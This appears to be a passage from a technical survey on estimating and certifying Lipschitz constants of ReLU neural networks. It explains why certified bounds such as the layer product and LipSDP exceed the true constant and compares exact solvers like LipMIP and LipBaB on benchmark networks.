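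### Sensitivity near the data and sensitivity anywhere

Lower bounds from data points and from a search over all inputs estimate different quantities, and neither is enough for a guarantee, which needs an upper bound over every input it covers. Suppose that the sign of the example function decides between two classes. At $x=3$ the output is 4, and the class changes at $x=0$, a distance of 3 away. Dividing the output by the true constant, 2, correctly guarantees that the class stays the same within a distance of 2. Dividing by the slope at the data points, 1, would give a distance of 4, which is wrong because moving by 3.5 to $x=-0.5$ gives an output of −1.

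A local constant would be enough if it covered the whole ball in which the guarantee must hold. Around $x=3$, the slope is 1 throughout a ball of radius 2, so the guaranteed distance is $\min(4/1, 2)=2$. A larger ball includes part of the steep interval, which raises the local constant to 2, and the guaranteed distance is again $4/2=2$. The slope at the input guarantees nothing because it covers only a ball of radius zero. A local constant can still guarantee a much longer distance than the global one when the steepest region is far from the input.

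Some uses need a bound over a wide region. Jordan and Dimakis point out that one Lipschitz bound can support a claim about a large set of inputs, while many other certificates cover a single input each. A controller can also drive a machine into states that its designers never recorded, and a bound that holds only near the recorded data does not cover those states. To judge a global bound on an image classifier, a search must be able to leave the data and even the valid pixel range. Plain L-BFGS allows this because it places no limits on $x$ and $y$. To judge a local bound, a search must keep both points inside the ball, or it may return a value above a correct certificate.

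## Theory: why certified bounds exceed the true constant

When a search finds the true constant, any remaining gap comes from the certificate. The layer-product bound can be too large for at least five reasons: misalignment between layers, which Scaman and Virmaux analysed, and dead neurons, biases, rescaled ReLU neurons and ill-conditioned weight matrices, which Kuang and colleagues describe. LipSDP removes the slack from rescaling but not from biases. Theorems about networks with random weights show how large the total slack can become.

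### Misalignment between layers

The layer-product bound is exact only if a single change in the input gets the greatest possible stretch in every layer. Let $v_k$ be the input direction that the weight matrix $W_k$ stretches most, and let $u_k$ be the direction in which the result points. Scaman and Virmaux note that the activation functions between two matrices would have to turn $u_k$ into $v_{k+1}$. But they can only multiply each coordinate by a slope between 0 and 1, so the best overlap they can produce is

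$$\max_{s_i\in[0,1]}\Big|\sum_i s_i\,u_{k,i}\,v_{k+1,i}\Big| .$$

If the largest singular value of each matrix is far above the others, the true constant is at most about the layer product times one overlap per activation layer. For the first activation layer, the overlap is the largest value of $|v_2^\top D u_1|$ over the diagonal matrices $D$ of possible activation slopes, where $u_1$ is the top left singular vector of the first matrix and $v_2$ is the top right singular vector of the second. In the absolute-value network from the first section, $u_1$ points along $(1,-1)$ and $v_2$ along $(1,1)$, so the overlap is 1/2, which reduces the bound of 2 to the true constant, 1.

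Scaman and Virmaux prove that for two independent, uniformly random directions, the best overlap tends to $1/\pi$ as the number of neurons grows. The best slopes are 1 wherever $u_iv_i$ is positive and 0 elsewhere, or the reverse. A random direction behaves like a list of independent standard normal numbers divided by the length of the list as a vector. The sum of the positive products therefore approaches the average of the positive part of $UV$, where $U$ and $V$ are independent standard normal variables. By symmetry, this average is half the average of $|UV|$:

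$$\tfrac12\,\mathbb E|U|\;\mathbb E|V|=\tfrac12\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}\,\sqrt{\tfrac2\pi}=\frac1\pi .$$

Each activation layer then multiplies the slack by at least $\pi$. With five weight matrices and four activation layers, the layer product is at least about $\pi^4\approx97$ times too large.

This result depends on the gap between singular values. Suppose that in every matrix the second singular value is a fraction $r$ of the first. For random directions, the theorem of Scaman and Virmaux then multiplies the bound by at most

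$$\sqrt{\frac{1-2r}{\pi^2}+2r+r^2}$$

per activation layer. This is 0.35 for $r=0.01$ and 0.54 for $r=0.1$, compared with $1/\pi\approx0.32$ in the limit. Above $r\approx0.41$ it exceeds 1, and the theorem no longer proves any slack. Scaman and Virmaux present the factor of $\pi$ as the best improvement one can hope for, because the directions in real networks are not independent and the singular values may be close together. On their trained ten-layer network, SeqLip, which exploits misalignment, lowered the layer product by a factor of 7.8. The ideal case would give $\pi^9$, about 30,000.

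### Dead neurons

A ReLU neuron is dead if its pre-activation is never positive. Its output is then always 0, but its weights still count in the layer product. Kuang and colleagues illustrate this with an example rather than a theorem:

$$y=\mathrm{ReLU}(1000x),\qquad z=\mathrm{ReLU}(-1000y).$$

Since $y$ is never negative, $z$ is always 0. The Lipschitz constant is therefore 0, but the layer-product bound is one million. LipSDP's bound is no lower because the method ignores biases, so its bound must also hold when the second neuron has a bias of 1. With that bias, the output falls with slope $-10^6$ for $x$ between 0 and $10^{-6}$.

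Nobody can remove this slack in general without knowing which values each neuron can take. Consider

$$z=\alpha\,\mathrm{ReLU}\big(b-a-\mathrm{ReLU}(y-a)\big),\qquad a<b,$$

where $y$ is the output of an earlier neuron and $\alpha$ is a million. The slope of $z$ with respect to $y$ is $-\alpha$ when $y$ lies between $a$ and $b$, and 0 otherwise. If $y$ varies within that interval, the network is very sensitive, and if $y$ never enters it, $z$ is constant. Finding the exact range of a neuron in a deep network is itself an NP-hard problem.

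### Biases

Kuang and colleagues prove that the layer-product bound is exact for a generic square weight matrix with one layer of activation functions and biases before or after it. Some input puts every neuron at the steepest point of its activation function at once, and the Jacobian there is the weight matrix times the steepest slope. With weight matrices on both sides of the activation layer, whether such an input exists depends on the biases.

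Kuang and colleagues prove that this matters for both ReLU and tanh. For each, they construct networks with one input, $N$ hidden neurons and one output whose layer-product bound grows in proportion to $N$. Changing only the biases moves the true constant from 0 to a value that also grows in proportion to $N$. For ReLU the proof uses, with $N$ even,

$$f(x)=\sum_{i=1}^{N}(-1)^i\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+b_i).$$

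Both weight matrices have norm $\sqrt N$, so the layer-product bound is $N$. If all the biases equal 1, neighbouring terms cancel and the Lipschitz constant is 0. If the biases alternate between 1 and −1, only the negative terms are on for inputs between −1 and 1, and the slope there is $-N/2$.

For this network LipSDP returns $N/2$. Equal weights $T=tI$ satisfy its condition when $t\ge N/2$ and $\rho\ge tN/2$, and taking equality in both gives $\sqrt\rho=N/2$. The bound cannot be smaller, because the network attains $N/2$ with the alternating biases. LipSDP therefore removes the factor of 2 due to misalignment but none of the slack due to the biases.

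The slack can be of order $N$ even when the true constant is not 0. If every bias is 1 except for one neuron with a positive sign, whose bias is −1, all pairs but one cancel and the true constant is 1. LipSDP gives $N/2$ and the layer product gives $N$. In a chain of $m$ such blocks, the true constant is at most 1. LipSDP's bound does not depend on the biases, and other biases would make every block reach its steepest slope at the same input, so the bound must be at least $(N/2)^m$. For three blocks of 100 neurons, that is 125,000. Kuang and colleagues also conclude that looseness grows exponentially with depth.

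Networks with sine activations have the same problem. A sum of $N$ sine neurons $\sin(x+b_i)$ has Lipschitz constant $N$ when all the biases are 0. If $N$ is even and the biases are successive multiples of $\pi$, neighbouring neurons cancel and the constant is 0. A certificate that ignores the biases must return at least $N$ in both cases.

Adding biases to a ReLU network can raise its Lipschitz constant but never lower it. Multiplying two inputs by a very large number makes the biases negligible, so the ratio of output change to input change approaches the ratio in the zero-bias network. *Optimal estimates for the $\ell^p$-Lipschitz constants of deep random ReLU neural networks* (Dirksen, Finke and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact to prove lower bounds.

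### Rescaling ReLU neurons

Multiplying the input of a ReLU by a positive number multiplies its output by the same number. One can therefore divide a neuron's incoming weights and bias by $\lambda$ and multiply its outgoing weights by $\lambda$ without changing the function. Kuang and colleagues conclude that every ReLU network has an equivalent version whose layer-product bound is as large as one likes. (Their proof assumes generic weights, and the layer needs at least two neurons, because with a single neuron the two factors cancel in the product.)

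Rescaling one neuron of the absolute-value network gives

$$|x|=\lambda\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x/\lambda)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x).$$

The weight matrices now have norms $\sqrt{1+1/\lambda^2}$ and $\sqrt{\lambda^2+1}$, and the product of these norms is $\lambda+1/\lambda$. This product is 2 at $\lambda=1$ and 100.01 at $\lambda=100$, while the true constant stays at 1.

LipSDP with one free weight per neuron returns the same bound for every such version. Let $\Lambda$ be the diagonal matrix of scaling factors, so that the new weight matrices are $\Lambda^{-1}W_1$ and $W_2\Lambda$. If a diagonal matrix $T$ satisfies the LipSDP condition for the old weights, then $\Lambda T\Lambda$ satisfies it for the new ones with the same $\rho$:

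$$M_{\text{new}}(\rho,\Lambda T\Lambda)=\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\0&\Lambda\end{bmatrix}M_{\text{old}}(\rho,T)\begin{bmatrix}I&0\\0&\Lambda\end{bmatrix}.$$

Multiplying a symmetric matrix on both sides by the same invertible symmetric matrix cannot create a positive eigenvalue. The LipSDP-Layer bound can still change under rescaling, because LipSDP-Layer uses a single weight per layer and the diagonal entries of $\Lambda T\Lambda$ are generally unequal. On the rescaled absolute-value network it returns $(\lambda+1/\lambda)/2$, which is about 50 at $\lambda=100$.

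The layer product can also shed this slack if one searches for good scaling factors. For any activation function with slopes between −1 and 1, Kuang and colleagues derive the certificate

$$L(f)\le\inf_{\Lambda_1,\dots,\Lambda_{K-1}}\|W_K\Lambda_{K-1}\|_2\,\|\Lambda_{K-1}^{-1}W_{K-1}\Lambda_{K-2}\|_2\cdots\|\Lambda_1^{-1}W_1\|_2 .$$

The bound holds even for tanh, where rescaling the weights would change the function. The slope matrices $S$ in the Jacobian are diagonal, so $\Lambda^{-1}S\Lambda=S$ for any invertible diagonal $\Lambda$, and inserting $\Lambda^{-1}$ and $\Lambda$ does not change the Jacobian. On one trained network, searching over $\Lambda$ closed more than half of the gap between the layer product and a semidefinite bound.

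### Ill-conditioned weight matrices

The condition number of an invertible matrix is its largest singular value divided by its smallest. A matrix with condition number 1 stretches all directions equally. Kuang and colleagues study a simplified model without activation functions, in which the weight matrices are square and multiply to the identity, so the true constant is 1. They prove that three statements are equivalent: the layer-product bound equals 1, the weight matrices minimize the bound among all factorizations of the identity, and every weight matrix has condition number 1.

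The proof is short. The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms, so the bound is at least 1, and factorizations into orthogonal matrices reach 1. Now suppose that the bound equals 1. Since $W_{K-1}\cdots W_1$ is the inverse of $W_K$,

$$1=\|W_K\|_2\cdots\|W_1\|_2\ \ge\ \|W_K\|_2\,\|W_K^{-1}\|_2 .$$

The right-hand side is the condition number of $W_K$, which cannot be below 1, so it equals 1. By induction, the other matrices also have condition number 1. Conversely, a square matrix with condition number 1 is a multiple of an orthogonal matrix, and the norm of a product of such matrices equals the product of their norms.

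The diagonal matrices with entries $(10,1)$ and $(0.1,1)$ multiply to the identity, but their norms multiply to 10. These matrices are also misaligned, because the first matrix stretches the first coordinate most and the second matrix stretches the second coordinate most. In a linear network, misalignment does not loosen the norm-product bound if every matrix stretches all directions equally.

The theorem covers only linear networks. With ReLU, biases and unreachable activation patterns can make the bound loose even when the weights are orthogonal. Kuang and colleagues suggest that networks with more parameters than they need can often lower the bound without changing the function much, which motivates training with a penalty on the bound.

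The constructions for dead neurons, biases and rescaling prove how far a certified bound can exceed the true constant, but not how often trained networks contain such structures. Results for random networks describe typical cases, but only for one distribution of weights.

### Two-sided bounds for random ReLU networks

Geuchen, Stöger and colleagues (2023), in *Upper and Lower Bounds for the Lipschitz Constant of Random Neural Networks*, study ReLU networks with $d$ inputs, $H$ hidden layers of $N$ neurons, and one output. The hidden layers' weights are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance $2/N$, and the output layer's weights have variance 1. This is a variant of He initialization, a standard way to set weights before training. With zero biases, each hidden layer preserves the squared length of its input on average.

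For one hidden layer, they prove that the $\ell_2$ Lipschitz constant is of order $\sqrt d$ from above and below, with high probability. The width does not matter, and neither does the distribution of the biases. The lower bound is $\sqrt d/(4\sqrt2)$, and it rests on a fact about every ReLU network with one hidden layer and one output, random or not:

$$L(f)\ \ge\ \tfrac12\,\|W_2W_1\|_2 .$$

For a network with one hidden layer, half the norm of the multiplied weights, $\|W_2W_1\|_2/2$, is a valid lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. Let $v$ be the direction that $W_2W_1$ stretches most. Far out along $v$, the active neurons are those whose pre-activation grows along $v$. Far out in the opposite direction, the active neurons are those whose pre-activation falls along $v$. The network's slopes along $v$ in these two regions sum to a vector of norm $\|W_2W_1\|_2$, so at least one of them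 has norm at least half that. The factor 1/2 is the best possible, because the identity network's multiplied weights have norm 2 and its constant is 1. Nothing similar holds for deeper networks, since the dead-neuron example has a norm of one million and a constant of 0.

For several hidden layers, Geuchen and colleagues prove that, with high probability,

$$\tfrac14\sqrt d\ \le\ L(f)\ \le\ C\,(3\sqrt2)^H\sqrt{\ln\frac{eN}{d+1}}\;\sqrt d ,$$

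where $C$ is an unspecified constant. The lower bound requires symmetric bias distributions and a width of at least a constant times $dH^2$. The two bounds differ by a factor that is logarithmic in width and exponential in depth. At ten hidden layers, $(3\sqrt2)^H$ is about 1.9 million.

The exponential factor comes from the proof method. Geuchen and colleagues fix every layer except the last, count the possible activation patterns, and use the product of the layers' norms to bound how much a unit input change can grow before the last layer. The looseness of that product therefore carries over to their theoretical bound.

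Dirksen and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the earlier paper, avoid this step. With zero biases, multiplying an input by a positive number does not change which neurons are on, so only inputs at distance 1 from the origin matter. They cover this sphere with finitely many points and prove that the Jacobian up to the last hidden layer has a norm below a fixed constant at each of them, whatever the depth. Between neighbouring points only a small share of the neurons switch on or off, so the Jacobian changes little. For wide enough networks with zero biases, they find that

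$$L(f)\ \text{ is of order }\ \sqrt{d\,\ln(eH)},$$

with matching upper and lower bounds up to a constant. For a common type of random bias, such as normal numbers with mean 0, the upper bound becomes $\sqrt d\,(\sqrt H+\sqrt{\ln N})$ up to a constant, and the lower bound stays the same. The exponential gap between the bounds has therefore shrunk to roughly the square root of the depth.

In these networks, a search for the $\ell_2$ constant can improve only slightly on the gradient at a single input. At any nonzero input, the gradient norm is already of order $\sqrt d$, and the largest gradient norm is greater only by a factor of order $\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$, which is about 1.8 for ten hidden layers, apart from constants. The same holds for the $\ell_\infty$ norm, where the true constant is of order $d\sqrt{\ln(eH)}$. In the $\ell_1$ norm, however, the gradient at a single input gives a lower bound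 of order $\sqrt{\ln d}$, while the true constant is at least of order $\sqrt d$. With 784 inputs these are about 2.6 and 28, so a large gap ratio in the $\ell_1$ norm could come from the search falling short of the true constant.

### The layer product at initialization

The layer product grows much faster than the true constant. Zhou and Schoellig (2019), in *An Analysis of the Expressiveness of Deep Neural Network Architectures*, use the standard result that a matrix with $m$ rows, $n$ columns and independent normal entries of variance $\sigma^2$ has an expected norm of at most $\sigma(\sqrt m+\sqrt n)$. Multiplying these bounds over the layers gives an upper bound on the expected layer product, which grows exponentially with depth and polynomially with width if the variance is large enough. In their simulations, the formula came close to the products of sampled weight matrices. With He-type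 weights of variance $2/N$, every hidden layer after the first contributes a factor of about $2\sqrt2$.

LipSDP cannot remove all of this growth. Any bound that lets the activation slopes vary freely is at least the norm of the product of the weight matrices. For a random network, this norm is about $2^{H/2}\sqrt d$, because each square weight matrix lengthens a typical vector by a factor of about $\sqrt2$. The table applies to wide networks with zero biases.

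| Quantity | Approximate size | Growth per added hidden layer | Ten hidden layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| True $\ell_2$ constant, up to a constant factor | $\sqrt{d\ln(eH)}$ | close to 1 | $1.8\sqrt d$ |
| Least value of any bound with free slopes | $2^{H/2}\sqrt d$ | 1.41 | $32\sqrt d$ |
| Layer product | $\sqrt2\,(2\sqrt2)^{H-1}(\sqrt N+\sqrt d)$ | 2.83 | $16{,}384\,(\sqrt N+\sqrt d)$ |

The factor of $2\sqrt2$ per layer combines a factor of 2 from the weight matrix with a factor of $\sqrt2$ from the ReLUs. A square random matrix stretches its worst direction about twice as much as a typical one, and the layer product uses this worst-case stretch at every layer. At any fixed input, about half the neurons are off, which shortens a typical vector by a factor of $\sqrt2$. LipSDP could at best remove the factor of 2, and the $\sqrt2$ would remain because LipSDP's condition allows all neurons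 to be on together.

A layer product that grows quickly with depth does not by itself show that the bound is loose, because the true constant can grow quickly too. In a network with zero biases, scaling a weight matrix by a positive number scales both the true constant and the layer product by that number. With weights whose variance $\sigma^2$ does not depend on the width $N$, as in Zhou and Schoellig, each added hidden layer multiplies the true constant by about $\sigma\sqrt{N/2}$ and the layer product by about $2\sigma\sqrt N$. The ratio of the layer product to the true constant therefore grows by a factor of about $2\sqrt2$ per layer, whatever the variance.

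Zhou and Schoellig also conjecture that the true constant grows exponentially with depth. Their argument uses the norm of the product of the weight matrices as a lower bound on the true constant, which is invalid for deep ReLU networks. With He-type weights, that norm grows by a factor of $\sqrt2$ per layer, while the true constant hardly changes.

### From random weights to trained weights

These theorems apply to networks before training. The matching bounds of Dirksen and colleagues also require each layer's width to be at least a constant times $dH^6\ln(eH)$. For MNIST images with 784 pixels and a network with ten hidden layers, this expression is about 2.6 billion before the constant is applied. The growth rates in the table may still hold for narrower networks, but the theorems do not prove it.

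Training can also break the independence the proofs rely on. At a fixed input of a random network, the ReLUs switch on and off like independent coin flips, and each weight matrix is independent of the others. Gradient steps adjust all the layers to the same data, so neither property need hold after training. Dirksen and colleagues cite a bound for smooth activation functions that extends to trained networks in the lazy regime, where the weights stay close to their starting values, but this bound grows exponentially with depth. They leave the case of trained ReLU networks to future work.

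## Tests on networks whose Lipschitz constant is known exactly

The gap ratio combines how far the certified bound lies above the true Lipschitz constant with how far the sensitivity found by search falls below it, so separating the two requires knowing the true constant. Researchers either build a network to have a constant chosen in advance or compute the constant of a small network with an exact solver. Built networks can be any size, but they are much more regular than trained ones.

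### Networks built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1

The layer-product bound is exact when one input direction receives the greatest stretch in every layer and ReLU leaves it unchanged on the way. Piat, Fadili and colleagues (2022), in *Towards an Evaluation of Lipschitz Constant Estimation Algorithms*, build ReLU networks with this property. All layers have the same width, the biases are zero, and the weight matrices are

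$$W_k = O_k\,S_k\,O_{k-1}^\top .$$

Each $O_k$ is a random orthogonal matrix, and $S_k$ is a diagonal matrix whose first entry is 1 and whose other entries are random numbers between 0 and 1. $W_k$ never lengthens a vector, and it maps the first column of $O_{k-1}$ to the first column of $O_k$, which has the same length. The next matrix also preserves the length of that column, so the layers are aligned. However, ReLU would set any negative entries in the column to zero. Piat and colleagues therefore flip the sign of every row of $O_k$ that begins with a negative number. The matrix stays orthogonal, and ReLU now leaves its first column unchanged.

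For example, take two neurons per layer and the matrices

$$W_1=\begin{bmatrix}0.6&-0.4\\0.8&0.3\end{bmatrix},\qquad W_2=\begin{bmatrix}0.72&0.46\\0.04&0.72\end{bmatrix}.$$

The input $(1,0)$ becomes $(0.6,0.8)$ and then $(0.8,0.6)$, and all three vectors have length 1. Without the sign flip, the first layer might have produced $(0.6,-0.8)$, which ReLU would have shortened to $(0.6,0)$. Both matrices have norm 1, so the layer-product bound is 1. The zero input gives a zero output, so the ratio of output distance to input distance for the pair $(0,0)$ and $(1,0)$ is also 1. The Lipschitz constant is therefore exactly 1, and the same argument works at any depth and width.

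Piat and colleagues ran four methods on these networks at each combination of depth and width, and published the results as colour maps. LipSDP gave values very close to 1, but it could solve only the smaller networks. SeqLip with a genetic algorithm was also accurate on small networks but got worse as the number of weights grew. SeqLip with a greedy optimizer rarely gave the correct value. The fourth method took the largest ratio of output change to input change over random inputs. Its accuracy depended on width and not on depth, because the width of these networks is also the number of input dimensions to search. Piat and colleagues consider it a viable choice for networks with many weights, but they warn that its accuracy drops in high dimensions unless the number of samples rises.

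Whenever greedy SeqLip failed, it underestimated the true constant. In an aligned network, each of SeqLip's factors reaches its maximum of exactly 1 when every neuron is on, so a search that misses this maximum returns too small a value.

An accurate result on these networks says much less. The slope inequality behind LipSDP implies that ReLU never lengthens a change, because

$$\|\Delta v\|^2-\|\Delta z\|^2=2\,\Delta z\cdot(\Delta v-\Delta z)+\|\Delta v-\Delta z\|^2\ge 0 .$$

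LipSDP can apply this argument at every layer, so its bound never exceeds the layer product. On an aligned network the layer product is 1, so any valid bound at least as tight must also be 1. These networks have none of the slack described in the previous section. Piat and colleagues ran LipSDP-Network, the variant with the invalid coupling terms.

These networks also make it easy to search for a lower bound. A method only has to find the direction that the first weight matrix stretches most and follow it through the network. Piat and colleagues therefore expected greedy methods to do exceptionally well, and they warn that the comparison is biased. They treat it as a test that a method can fail, but passing it proves little. To make the networks harder, they suggest leaving the last layer misaligned, since no ReLU follows it and the constant remains easy to compute.

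They also tried a more general method, which alternates between searching for the most sensitive input and adjusting the weights until the sensitivity there matches a target. On networks with six layers of 30 neurons, the measured constants followed the targets. But the method relies on a search to measure the constant, so it cannot guarantee the value, and they did not use it to compare estimators.

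### The mixed-integer program LipMIP

Exact solvers work on networks without specially chosen weights. Jordan and Dimakis wrote the calculation of a ReLU network's gradient as a mixed-integer program, a set of linear constraints with some variables restricted to 0 or 1. Standard software can then maximize the gradient norm over all inputs in a region.

Each neuron gets a variable $a$ that is 1 if the neuron is on and 0 if it is off. Suppose that its pre-activation $v$ lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l<0<u$. The constraints

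$$l\,(1-a)\le v\le u\,a$$

then force $a$ to agree with the sign of $v$. The neuron's output is the product $y=av$, which is not linear, but four linear inequalities describe it exactly:

$$l\,a\le y\le u\,a,\qquad v-u(1-a)\le y\le v-l(1-a).$$

With $a=1$ the second pair gives $y=v$, and with $a=0$ the first pair gives $y=0$. The gradient computation uses the same operations in reverse order. It starts from the output weights and, at each layer, sets the entries of the neurons that are off to zero and multiplies by the transposed weight matrix. Every step is linear or a product with some $a$, so the same inequalities apply.

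For the $\ell_\infty$ distance at the input, LipMIP maximizes the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, using a few more yes-or-no variables to handle the signs. For the $\ell_1$ distance, it maximizes the largest absolute value instead. Both quantities are piecewise linear, which is why LipMIP covers these two norms and not the Euclidean one.

The ranges $l$ and $u$ come from quickly propagating intervals through the network. A neuron whose range lies entirely on one side of zero needs no variable, so the program is easier to solve on small regions. Jordan and Dimakis also tested two related methods that need less computation. LipLP lets each $a$ take any value between 0 and 1, which turns the problem into a linear program. FastLip, an earlier method, multiplies intervals through the backward pass and ignores any dependence between neurons.

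The function

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(-x-1)$$

shows how the methods differ on the interval from −2 to 2. It is the identity network with different biases. Its slope is $a_1+a_2$, which equals 1 for $|x|>1$ and 0 in between, because the first neuron needs $x>1$ and the second needs $x<-1$. FastLip treats both as undecided and returns 2, and LipSDP, which ignores the biases, also returns 2. In LipLP the constraints become $a_1\le(2+x)/3$ and $a_2\le(2-x)/3$, so the sum cannot exceed 4/3. LipMIP returns the true constant, 1.

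### Certificates compared with exact values

Jordan and Dimakis used LipMIP to measure how far each estimator was from the true $\ell_\infty$ constant. On MNIST, they trained 20 networks to tell ones from sevens, each with 784 inputs and three hidden layers of 20 neurons, and tested the estimators on 20 balls of radius 0.1 per network. On synthetic data, they trained 20 networks with ten inputs and three hidden layers, and tested the estimators on the unit cube. The paper gives the size of these networks as 70 hidden neurons in one place and 80 in another. The ratios below are averages of the estimate divided by the true constant.

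| Method | MNIST ratio | MNIST seconds | Synthetic ratio | Synthetic seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP (exact) | 1 | 69 | 1 | 39 |
| LipLP | 1.39 | 0.23 | 4.62 | 0.03 |
| FastLip | 1.63 | 0.002 | 4.88 | 0.001 |
| LipSDP-Network | 2.14 | 21 | 1.39 | 2.7 |
| Greedy SeqLip | 2.20 | 0.02 | 1.99 | 0.02 |
| Layer product | 3.13 | under 0.001 | 10.97 | under 0.001 |

The ranking of the methods depends on the region. LipLP and FastLip did best on the small balls, where interval propagation can show that many neurons are always active or always inactive. It can do this for fewer neurons on the whole unit cube, where the two methods' bounds were more than four times the exact constant. LipSDP, SeqLip and the layer product give global bounds, which don't depend on the region, so part of their excess on the small balls is the difference between the local and global constants.

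When the true constant is known, the gap ratio can be split into two factors, the bound's overestimate and the search's underestimate. On the synthetic networks, random sampling underestimated the constant by a factor of 1.49 and LipSDP-Network overestimated it by a factor of 1.39, so the gap ratio between them would have been about 2.1. The layer product overestimated the constant by a factor of about 11, which would have made its gap ratio about 16.

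Norm conversion accounts for some of the remaining excess. LipSDP, SeqLip and the layer product bound the $\ell_2$ constant, so Jordan and Dimakis multiplied them by $\sqrt d$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. If $U$ is an $\ell_2$ bound and $L_2$ and $L_\infty$ are the true constants on the region, then $L_\infty\le\sqrt d\,L_2$, and therefore

$$\frac{U}{L_2}\le\frac{\sqrt d\,U}{L_\infty}.$$

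The conversion can only make a bound look looser, so in the $\ell_2$ norm the layer product was on average at most 3.13 times the true constant on the MNIST networks and at most 10.97 times on the synthetic ones. LipSDP-Network includes the invalid coupling terms, which can only lower its value, so a correct LipSDP bound may be higher than the table shows.

Jordan and Dimakis repeated the comparison for the $\ell_1$ distance, but the errors they report for LipSDP and SeqLip are too large. On MNIST networks of the same size, with balls of radius 0.1, they report that LipSDP's bound is 162 times too high and the layer product only 10.6 times. They again multiplied the LipSDP value by $\sqrt{784}=28$, but this norm needs no such factor, because the $\ell_2$ distance between two points never exceeds the $\ell_1$ distance, so an $\ell_2$ bound is already a valid $\ell_1$ bound. Without the factor,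 LipSDP's bound is about 5.8 times too high. The layer-product figure cannot include the factor, because dividing it by 28 would put a proven upper bound below the true constant. On random networks with 16 inputs and two hidden layers of 16 neurons, removing the factor of $\sqrt{16}=4$ lowers LipSDP's ratio to the true constant from 6.6 to 1.65.

### Changes with width, depth and training

Jordan and Dimakis used the same solver to compute the true constant for networks of different sizes, all with two inputs and trained on one synthetic dataset. In one experiment they varied the width of two hidden layers, and in another they varied the number of hidden layers, each with 20 neurons. As width increased, the true constant rose only slightly, while the absolute error of the faster estimators kept growing. The estimates rose exponentially with depth.

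Another experiment used a network with hidden layers of 20, 40 and 20 neurons, trained for 1,000 passes over 256 points. The true constant grew during training, and so did the estimators' absolute error. The ratio of the estimates to the true constant did not necessarily grow, because the absolute error of a bound that is always twice the constant also grows with the constant.

Jordan and Dimakis then compared training methods on the same architecture and dataset. Adversarial training, which replaces the training points with versions altered to fool the network, gave the smallest true constant of any method they tried. A penalty on the squared weights gave a larger constant than training with no penalty. Both results come from one small problem with two inputs. They also chose the strength of the weight penalties so that accuracy did not suffer, and a stronger penalty might behave differently.

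### Branch and bound with LipBaB

*LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) computes the exact constant for any $\ell_p$ norm, including the Euclidean one, over a bounded region or the whole input space. It first finds which neurons are on, off or undecided, then multiplies the weight matrices with the interval from 0 to 1 in place of each undecided slope. This gives a range for every entry of the Jacobian. Taking the largest absolute value in each range gives a matrix whose norm is an upper bound on the constant.

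To tighten the bound, the algorithm picks an undecided neuron in the earliest layer that has one and splits the region into the inputs that turn it on and those that turn it off. Since no neuron in an earlier layer is undecided, the boundary between the two parts is flat, and a linear program can check whether each part contains any input. It always splits the part with the highest bound next. Once a part has no undecided neurons left, its Jacobian norm is known exactly, and the search ends when no other part has a bound above that norm.

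For the function in the LipMIP example, the algorithm starts with a bound of 2 and splits on the first neuron, at $x=1$. Above 1, the second neuron is off and the slope is exactly 1. Below 1, the first neuron is off and the second contributes at most 1 to the slope. Both parts have a bound of 1, so the search stops without visiting all three linear regions. If a network has $p$ linear regions in the input domain, the algorithm creates at most $2p-1$ subproblems.

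Bhowmick and colleagues tested one network on the Iris flower dataset and three on synthetic data with ten inputs. The table gives their $\ell_2$ results over the unit cube for the Iris network and over a cube with sides of length 0.1 for the synthetic-data networks.

| Hidden layers | Hidden neurons | First bound | Exact constant | Ratio | Seconds to exact value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 5 | 10 | 8.81 | 6.77 | 1.30 | 0.09 |
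| 15, 10 | 25 | 13.02 | 9.53 | 1.37 | 0.28 |
| 20, 15, 10 | 45 | 101.94 | 40.06 | 2.54 | 3.35 |
| 30, 30, 30 | 90 | 139.81 | 19.46 | 7.18 | 78.88 |

The first bound, which comes from intervals alone, became much looser on the larger networks. For the largest network, it was also about 7 times the true constant in the $\ell_1$ and $\ell_\infty$ norms. The search lowered the bound from 139.8 to 28.5, or 1.46 times the true constant, in 26 seconds, then took another 53 seconds to close the remaining gap.

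Splitting can also remove slack that LipSDP alone cannot, which is the appeal of combining a semidefinite program with an exponential-time search. Once a split fixes the first neuron in the function above, a semidefinite program that uses this information gives a bound of 1 on each side instead of 2.

*ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends LipBaB to any piecewise linear network, including those with max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in a group of neurons, and GroupSort, which sorts the values within each group. Designers of 1-Lipschitz networks often prefer GroupSort to ReLU. ExLipBaB can also discard weak branches earlier because it starts with a lower bound from the Jacobian norms at a few random points, while LipBaB starts from zero.

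### Kinks and numerical tolerance

Exact solvers differ in how they treat inputs at which a pre-activation is exactly zero. LipMIP allows the neuron to be either on or off there, so it returns 2 for the identity network without biases, whose kinks are not in general position. LipBaB considers only inputs strictly on one side of each kink and returns the true constant, 1.

Sbihi, Jan and Couellan (2024), in *MIQCQP reformulation of the ReLU neural networks Lipschitz constant estimation problem*, use this difference to define an upper and a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. The upper bound $\overline L$ allows either state for a neuron whose pre-activation is zero, while the lower bound $\underline L$ includes only activation patterns that occur with every pre-activation nonzero. For almost every choice of weights and biases, the two bounds coincide and therefore equal the constant.

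Solvers cannot handle strict inequalities, so Sbihi and colleagues replace them with a margin $\varepsilon$:

$$\big(a-\tfrac12\big)\,v\ge\varepsilon ,$$

which keeps every pre-activation at least $2\varepsilon$ away from zero. The result $\underline L_\varepsilon$ is still a valid lower bound, but a large margin can hide narrow regions. The function $\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1)-\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$ has slope 1 between −1 and 1 and is flat elsewhere. With $\varepsilon$ up to 0.5 the program finds the constant, 1, and with any larger margin it returns 0. If all biases are zero and the region is the whole space, no margin causes a loss, because multiplying an input by a large number moves every nonzero pre-activation as far from zero as needed.

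Their program also keeps the products between variables instead of replacing them with linear inequalities. It follows a direction $y$ of length at most 1 through the active neurons and maximizes the squared length of the result. The objective and constraints are then quadratic, so the program can handle the Euclidean norm directly. They expect the constraints to reduce the number of branches, but they give no experiments, so the gain in speed is unknown.

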